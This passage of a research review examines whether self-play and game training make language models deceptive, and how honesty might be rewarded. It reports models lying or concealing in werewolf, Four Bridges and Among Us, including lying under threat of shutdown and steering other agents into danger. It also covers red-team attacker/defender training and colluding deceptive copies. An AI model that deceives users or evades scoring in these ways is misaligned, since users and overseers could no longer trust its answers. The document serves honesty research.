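Between the end of imitation and update 240, falsification fell by about 16 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 23), and partial lies rose by about 18. The share of truthful dialogues did not change significantly. A customer asking about the zipper was less likely to hear an outright lie but no more likely to learn about the fault. Counting only false statements would have made it look as if the game had made the model more honest.

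The shift resembles what happened in the games, but the experiment doesn't show that the need to deceive caused it. He and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the same amount of reinforcement learning on tasks with nothing to hide, and such a model might also have become vaguer. The largest change also came at 240 updates, when the model was already overfitting. By then it was winning fewer of the new games, and 8.7% of its moves in them were malformed.

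The games also reward honesty in some roles. Villagers win by finding out who the werewolves are, so they have a reason to share what they know with their teammates. Accordingly, the share of Seers who announced what they had learned rose from 35% to 63% with training. Players in Kuhn poker have no such reason to share what they know. The same weights learned to share information when playing villagers and to frame innocent people when playing werewolves, so either habit could have influenced the dialogues. The games are also not strictly zero-sum, because both sides lose at Insider if nobody guesses the word.

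The skills also transferred unevenly. After 180 updates, the model's win rate on the hidden side had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never faced. Its win rate on the majority side rose by about 16 points against both. The model had apparently learned to fool Gemma in particular, although its preference for vague deception also appeared in conversations with GPT-6-Luna.

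### Winning a game about lying

Liu and colleagues tested SPIRAL's models on Truth and Deception, a game they had not played in training. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions and then picks the statement they think is true. After training on SPIRAL's three games, the model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. Results from the other models in the comparison suggest an explanation other than self-play teaching deceit.

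| Model with four billion parameters | Wins at Truth and Deception |
|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 49.6% |
| Instruction-trained model, no game practice | 75.5% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe only | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker only | 81.6% |
| Trained on Simple Negotiation only | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three games | 84.0% |

Training on tic-tac-toe alone produced 30 of the 34 points, even though the game has no hidden information for players to lie about. As with Pig Dice, most of the gain probably came from learning to follow rules and answer in the expected format.

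The remaining differences might reflect something learned from bargaining or bluffing. When the three single-game models played one another, the negotiation model won 55.8% of its games of Truth and Deception. But Liu and colleagues do not separate wins as the deceiver from wins as the questioner. If each model played both seats equally often, an 84% win rate means at least 68% as the deceiver, while the untrained model's 49.6% is compatible with anything from 0% to 99%. The figures therefore don't show whether the model became better at deceiving or at detecting deception.

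### When win-loss rewards teach little

A model can also fail to learn the game. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player in six social deduction games, with fixed models as the other players. The trained player received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. In Avalon, where good and evil players vote on teams for missions, it rose from 0.23 to about 0.39. The reward stayed fairly high throughout only in Secret Hitler, a game of elections and policies, where it averaged about 0.61.

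They attribute this to the reward, which mixes together everything that happened in a long conversation. The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. Even after his side has lost the missions, he can still win by naming the player who is playing Merlin, so his reward depends heavily on that guess. Assassins improved steadily while their messages became shorter. They mostly agreed with whatever the others said and saved their effort for the final guess.

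Rewarding deception directly also made models better at it. In One Night Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues trained a player who knows the werewolf's identity and rewarded it when the other players voted for an innocent target of its choice. DeepSeek-7B's success at this rose by 28.7 percentage points, but a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters gained only 2.1 points.

He and colleagues obtained much better results from wins and losses, perhaps because their model had already imitated good players and because they compared eight games from the same starting position. A reward too noisy to teach the game is unlikely to teach the deception the game calls for. An honesty test after such training could show no change simply because the model had learned very little.

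### Deception in games without any training on them

Models also deceive in games they were not trained to play. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) placed four AI agents in a Minecraft-based world with three food rooms and one deadly room. Only one agent knew which room was deadly. The agents could send messages before each had to choose a room. An agent alone in a food room scored 2 points, two agents in the same food room scored 1 each, and three or more scored nothing. An agent in the deadly room lost a point.

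If all four agents avoid the deadly room and spread out as evenly as possible, two of them have to share a food room, so the scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1. If one agent enters the deadly room, the other three can each have a food room alone, so the scores are 2, 2, 2 and −1. Secrecy therefore helps the informed agent get a room alone but lowers the total score from 6 to 5, so the game is not zero-sum.

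Casey and colleagues tested eight frontier models as the informed agent, with 49 runs each. They classed 73% of the runs as deceptive, from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Their broad definition of deception includes keeping quiet while others walk into danger. Claude Opus 5 went beyond silence in 90% of its runs by suggesting the deadly room to another agent. Across all models, they put only one of the 392 runs in the category for false statements. The prompt told every agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, so the models may have treated silence as part of the game.

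Deception became much rarer in six of the eight models when the prompt told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly. GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate fell from 90% to 0%. But the number of runs in the false-statement category rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information. Once the others knew to ask, staying silent was harder, and the informed agents had to tell the truth or lie outright. Most told the truth, and 28 of the 42 false-statement runs came from Grok 4.6.

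*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for outright lies based on 20 Questions. The model secretly chose an object from a short list and answered some questions about it. The researchers then copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy, such as the apple, the banana or the pear. A model that answered "no" in every copy had denied choosing the object it had picked.

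When the prompt gave only the rules, none of the three models lied in this way. When it added that the model would lose if the user identified the object, the rates were 0% for GPT-4o, 0.32% for Qwen-3-235B and 1.28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it threatened to shut the model down for losing, the rates were 0%, 42% and 26.72%. The prospect of losing the game was therefore almost never enough alone to make these models lie, though all three are older than those in *Four Bridges*. The experiment didn't train the models to win, so the result doesn't predict the effect of training on thousands of rewarded games.

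In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had Llama 3.2 models play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill crew members while the crew tries to complete tasks and vote the impostors out. The models deceived mostly by equivocating, with vague or hedged statements, and rarely told outright falsehoods. Deception increased under social pressure but had no reliable link to winning.

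If deception doesn't help a player win, training on wins shouldn't reinforce it. But this result covers untrained deception, and practice might make it more effective, as the hidden side's gains against Gemma suggest. The impostors also won most games, so skilful talk had less room to make a difference.

These findings make it harder to measure what training does. A model that already deceives in every run of a test can't score worse after training. A model that misleads by omission will seem honest on a test that counts only false statements, so the test in *Lying to Win* would miss most of the deception in *Four Bridges*.

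### Whether dishonesty spreads from a narrow task

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can change its behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extends to honesty. They trained models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, then measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. On one part of the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.3 for honesty after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics.

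Small amounts of bad data sometimes reduced honesty. When Hu and colleagues made bad medical advice 1% of an otherwise ordinary instruction dataset, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B ended 25% below that of the original model, while the score of Llama-3.1-8B fell only 8%. Results on another benchmark, DeceptionBench, were less consistent. Llama deceived in 21.1% of cases when trained with 5% bad data, compared with 25.7% when trained on clean data alone.

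There are reasons to expect less of this effect from games that reward misleading an opponent, even though 1% of bad medical advice can cause it and a model may play thousands of games. A wrong medical answer misleads someone who has asked for help, and a model trained on many such answers may learn that this is how an assistant behaves. The rules of poker allow bluffing, and the prompt makes clear that a game is in progress, so the model can learn to bluff without learning anything about how to treat a patient.

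The imitation stage in He and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this view. The three teacher models each played 27 matches on the majority side in each of the three games, 243 in total, so at least 49 of the 292 winning matches came from the hidden side, whose players often have to mislead the others. Yet after imitating the winning matches, the model was truthful in 26.2% of the AI-LieDar dialogues, up from 15.5%. Its replies had also become about half as long, which may have left less room for invented reassurance, and it may have picked up more careful habits from its teachers.

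The protection is incomplete because the reward doesn't teach a model where the game ends. A model that learns to conceal its interests in negotiation games may later negotiate for a real customer in a conversation that looks much the same. Honesty can also carry over from other tasks into games. Casey and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B deceived in 86% of its runs of *Four Bridges*, but in only 6% after honesty training on quite different material. This suggests that habits learned in games may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere.

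### The missing experiment

A direct test would measure a model's honesty before and after two-player zero-sum self-play and compare the change with the change in a model trained without an opponent. Neither Liu and colleagues nor He and colleagues report such a test. He and colleagues come closest, but they tested honesty in the model that had played against Gemma, not the one that had played against itself. As a first step, they could run AI-LieDar on the self-play model from update 40, before it collapsed.

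A fuller experiment would start from a model that already follows instructions, since a base model's answers would change just from learning to answer questions. One copy would learn by self-play on games with no conversation, such as Kuhn poker, and another on games in which players negotiate in words. A control copy would receive the same number of updates on puzzles with known answers. If only the negotiating copy became less honest, the cause would be practice in misleading talk. If both self-play copies became less honest and the control did not, competition itself would be the likelier cause.

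The tests would have to count concealment separately from false statements and include ordinary requests in which the model has nothing to gain by lying. They would also need more dialogues than the 290 in He and colleagues' comparison, which had an uncertainty of nearly 7 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 1,400 dialogues. Separating the effect of the games from chance differences between training runs would take several runs.

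## Making honesty pay without anyone who knows the truth

Tests of honesty can measure the damage a game does, but they don't reward a model for being honest while it plays. The payoffs have to do that, and in many of the games so far they don't depend on the facts. Some researchers have a program check part of the task instead of relying on a judge who knows the answers. Others score each player's answer by comparing it with the other players' answers.

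### Problems that a Python interpreter can check

Anyone can find out what a program does by running it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built the Absolute Zero Reasoner on this fact. One model plays both a proposer, which sets programming problems, and a solver, which answers them:

1. The proposer looks at a few earlier problems and writes a new program with an input.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs.
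3. The solver receives the program, input and output with one of them missing. It has to predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write a program that fits some examples.
4. The interpreter checks the answer. Any input that produces the right output counts, and a program must also work on examples the solver has not seen.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer gets 1 − r, where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none succeed. If the solver tries a problem eight times, the proposer gets 0.75 when two attempts succeed and 0.875 when only one does. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the solver can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty.

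The proposer's reward and the solver's average reward add up to 1 whenever at least one attempt succeeds, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The exception for unsolvable problems keeps the proposer from gaining by posing them. In training, penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting also keep the rewards from always adding up to exactly 1.

Without any human-written problems, this training raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 23.9 to 39.1 and its coding score from 56.6 to 61.6. Chae and colleagues instead rewarded the proposer most when half the attempts succeeded, and accuracy on their validation problems fell by 2%.

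No argument from the solver can make the interpreter accept a wrong answer, so the solver's best strategy, whatever the proposer does, is to give the answer it considers most likely to be right. This strategy is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, but this result applies only to questions about short programs that always give the same output. The solver also has no incentive to admit that it doesn't know, since that scores the same as a wrong guess.

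The interpreter also doesn't check the message the proposer writes to describe a program that the solver has to write. Zhao and colleagues place no limits on this message. A misleading description makes the problem harder, which raises the proposer's reward as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. Comparing the messages with the programs throughout training would show whether proposers learn to write misleading ones.

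In another game, from *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model solved mathematics problems with known answers. If its solution was wrong, a helpful critic pointed out the error. If it was right, a misleading critic invented an error and earned a reward when the solver gave up the correct answer. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 49.4 to 51.7. The solver became harder to mislead, but the misleading critic learned to lie better, even though a program checked every solution. Wang, Li and colleagues updated each role as a separate model, so the solver did not learn the critic's tricks directly, whereas Absolute Zero trains both roles in the same weights.

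Zhao and colleagues also report that a version trained from Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote alarming passages in its reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". The reward could not discourage these passages because the interpreter scores only the final answer.

### Questions from documents

Most subjects have no interpreter to check answers, so *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents instead. A model playing the Challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and copies down the answer. The same model, playing the Reasoner, answers without seeing the passage and earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the Challenger's.

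The Challenger's reward is 1 when four of the Reasoner's eight attempts succeed, about 0.37 when one or seven do, and 0.04 when none or all do. The Challenger therefore earns the most when the Reasoner succeeds half the time, so the game is not zero-sum.

Liu, Jin and colleagues argue that self-play without documents tends to stall because the model trains on its own factual errors and because the player who writes the questions knows nothing that the other doesn't. Their method raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8 to 44.9. They also tested later versions of each role against a fixed early version of the other. Later Challengers cut the early Reasoner's success rate from 55% to 35%, and the Reasoner's success rate against the early Challenger rose from 55% to 85% in later versions. This is better evidence against cycling than SPIRAL's win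 rates against its own recent versions.

The Reasoner's best strategy is to give whatever answer the Challenger wrote down. That answer is true if the document is right and the Challenger has read it correctly, but the automatic check covers only the format of the question and answer. If a document dates a treaty to 1850 and the Reasoner gives the correct year, 1848, it loses. A mostly accurate collection of documents will still push the model towards true answers, but the model learns to match the documents.

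### Responses that a classifier calls safe

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Self-RedTeam*, in which one model plays both an attacker, which tries to provoke bad responses, and a defender, which has to respond well. The paper includes a proof about the game's equilibrium.

The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, for example by disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. The defender responds, and WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion parameters, labels the request and the response. The defender gains points for a harmless response, for refusing a harmful request and for answering a harmless one. It loses points otherwise, and the attacker's score from these labels is the negative of the defender's. Without the harmless requests, the defender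 could win by refusing everything.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt, as judged by the scoring model. The proof assumes that an unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one, including a refusal, scores at least 0:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender responds unsafely to some prompt.
2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender to −1.
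3. The attacker at equilibrium must do at least as well as that, so the defender's score there is also −1.
4. A defender that refused every request would score at least 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

The theorem describes equilibria but does not guarantee that training will reach one. It also leaves out some of the rewards used in training, such as the attacker's bonus for keeping the original intent of a request. Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on which strategies the players may use. Under one such limit, the defender may not refuse harmless requests, which rules out the defender in step 4 that refuses everything. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers the others safely, if such a defender exists.

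The proof also assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, whereas language models usually choose their responses partly at random. Suppose harmful requests can earn the defender at most 0, while some harmless question earns it 0.5 for a good answer and −1 for an unsafe one. A defender that answers this question unsafely one time in three still averages ⅔ × 0.5 − ⅓ × 1 = 0. An attacker would gain nothing by switching to this question, so the defender can still answer it unsafely at equilibrium.

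The trained models were safer but remained exploitable. On one set of adversarial prompts, attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 8.0% of the time after training, down from 16.9%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The training game has only one turn, so the model got no practice against multi-turn attacks.

Even a perfect equilibrium would guarantee only that the classifier labels the responses safe. If someone asks why aeroplane wings produce lift, the popular false explanation is harmless and not a refusal, so it earns the same reward from the classifier as the true one. A defender that refuses a harmful request by falsely claiming not to know the answer also earns the full reward.

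### Prelec's truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) proposes a way to reward honesty without checking any facts. Each player gives their own answer and predicts how the others will answer. The score favours answers that are more common than the players predicted.

This works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who disliked a film expects more people to dislike it than someone who enjoyed it does. Each player should therefore expect the group to underestimate how many people share that player's view.

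A player who gives answer k receives

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of players who gave answer j, yⱼ is the player's own prediction of that share, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part is the information score, which is positive if the player's answer is more common than players collectively predicted. The second part, weighted by α, is the prediction score, which is highest when the player's prediction matches the actual shares.

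Suppose a large group of reviewers inspects a program that has a fault with probability ½. If there is a fault, 40% of reviewers notice something wrong. If there isn't, 10% still think they do. A reviewer who notices something puts the probability of a fault at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and so expects 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of the group to report a fault. A reviewer who notices nothing puts the probability at 0.4 and expects 22% to report a fault.

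Now suppose the program does have a fault and everyone is honest.

| | Reports a fault | Reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of reviewers | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of the predictions | 26.2% | 73.0% |
| Information score | +0.424 | −0.196 |
| Prediction score | −0.008 | −0.082 |
| Total with α = 1 | +0.416 | −0.277 |

The reviewers who noticed the fault win, although a majority vote would have gone against them.

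Reviewers don't know in advance whether they are right, but honesty is still their best choice. Counting both possibilities, a reviewer who noticed something expects an information score of 0.17 for reporting a fault and −0.12 for hiding it. One who noticed nothing expects 0.02 for admitting it and −0.33 for inventing a fault. An honest prediction is also best, because the prediction score uses a logarithm, which gives the highest average score to reviewers who report what they really expect.

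The totals in the table cancel, since 0.4 × 0.416 equals 0.6 × 0.277 apart from rounding. This happens whenever α = 1. Averaged over all players, the information score is Σ x̄ⱼ ln(x̄ⱼ / ȳⱼ). The average of ln yⱼ over the players is ln ȳⱼ, so the average prediction score is Σ x̄ⱼ ln(ȳⱼ / x̄ⱼ), which is the same number with the opposite sign. The game is therefore zero-sum without a judge, and honesty is an equilibrium.

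This is consistent with the hidden coin example, where payoffs that were the same in every world gave honesty no advantage, because that game had only two debaters and both had seen the coin. Here there are many reviewers, and they have seen different things. The number of players matters because in a two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs depend only on the players' reports, each player can guarantee the value of the game while ignoring everything it has seen, so honesty can never be strictly better than an uninformative strategy. That guarantee no longer holds with more players.

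### What the serum requires

Prelec's result needs private signals, a shared prior and many players. A private signal is something only one player has observed, such as a reviewer's impression of the program. The signals must also affect what players expect the others to answer, or their predictions would carry no information. A shared prior means the players agree on the probabilities (here ½, 40% and 10%) before they look. With many players, no single answer can noticeably change the averages.

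Even when these conditions hold, the game has other equilibria. If every reviewer flips a coin to choose an answer and predicts an even split, both answers earn an information score of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, and no reviewer gains by being honest. If every reviewer reports the opposite of what they noticed and predicts accordingly, they earn the same scores as they would by being honest, because the formula doesn't depend on what the answers mean.

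With α = 1, the average score is always zero, so players have no reason to prefer the honest equilibrium. A smaller α gives them one, but the game is then no longer zero-sum. With α = ½, the honest reviewers in the example score about 0.03 on average, while the coin-flippers still score zero.

Copies of one model fit these conditions poorly. If they receive the same question, they have the same evidence and much the same knowledge, so their answers differ mainly because of random sampling. They also share errors, so if none of them can detect a subtle fault, they will all honestly report that there is none, and adding copies will not reveal it. If all of them can detect it, each can infer that the others can too, so a false answer that they all give is as easy to predict as the true one. Showing each copy a different part of the evidence would restore some private information.

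An equilibrium protects against one player changing its strategy alone, but a training update to shared weights changes every copy at once. The copies could therefore drift together towards reversed or random answers.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a related method, peer prediction, to language models. The players, called participants, only have to answer the question. A separate model, the expert, makes the predictions:

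1. The expert estimates how likely one participant, the target, was to give the answer it gave.
2. The expert then reads the answer of another participant, the source, and makes a new estimate.
3. The source's score is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one.
4. The process repeats until every participant has been the source for every other.

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the source earns ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The game is not zero-sum, because participants whose answers help predict one another's can all gain.

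When all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected payoff. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different priors, provided there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population. The number their formula requires depends on how strongly one answer can predict another and how far the models' priors differ. If both quantities, measured on a logarithmic scale, are 1 and there are four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice.

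Qiu and colleagues used far fewer in their training experiment. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. The only expert was SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it with DPO on 120,000 of these pairs. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training it on the verdicts of a judge with seven billion parameters worked less well.

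The pairs came from a group in which most participants were honest. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver among four participants scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With the smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four deceived. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover collusion. This limits the method's use in self-play, because if training pushes a shared model towards deception, most or all of its copies will deceive.

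The researchers also tested whether the scores work only because honest answers resemble one another. When they used participants from different model families, or equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, the method still worked best with an expert much weaker than the participants. They think this is because a weak expert has to rely on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more, while a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone.

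The results vary a lot between experts and subjects. Qiu and colleagues paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model on each question, and the honest copy scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models, where guessing would give 50%. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, scores had a slight negative correlation with correctness (−0.16), while the verdicts of a judge of the same size had a positive one (0.24). The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. The method seems least reliable for facts that people can't check themselves, which are the ones they are most likely to ask a chatbot for.

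### Feedback inside a closed system

The interpreter, the documents, the classifier and the other players all supply feedback from inside the training process. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) examines what such feedback can achieve in a closed system, which takes in nothing from outside while it learns. An outside observer judges whether the system is improving, but that judgement cannot influence training, so the system has to learn from internal substitutes, such as a reward function or a critic.

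He argues that a closed system can master any ability if its feedback is informative and keeps matching the observer's goal as the system changes, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough computing power. Reinforcement learning can correct a model's behaviour when the feedback is right, but it can't correct the feedback itself, so more training on a flawed reward makes the model better at exploiting the flaw.

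Schaul's main example is a system that writes mathematical proofs for a proof-checking program and adds new lemmas until one day it proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. He points out that this example avoids most of the difficulty, because the checker's verdict is exactly what the observer wants to know. He doesn't think any current training method for language models gives good enough feedback for a closed system. Predicting text is only loosely related to how people use the model, and a reward model fitted to human preferences can be exploited.

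Schaul suggests training on many narrow games instead of a single general one, since it is easier to write a reliable score for a narrow game. Something would still have to choose the games, but it would only need to judge whether a game helps overall, and it could do so after the model had played for a while. The argument is theoretical, and Schaul reports no experiment. The choice of games would also still depend on some measure of what the observer wants.

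Measuring honesty doesn't require someone who knows the truth. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark only compares a model's answers with one another, so it can detect some lies about questions that nobody can answer. A developer could use it to discard games that make a model less honest. Using this comparison as a training reward would be riskier, because a model could score well by telling the same lie every time.
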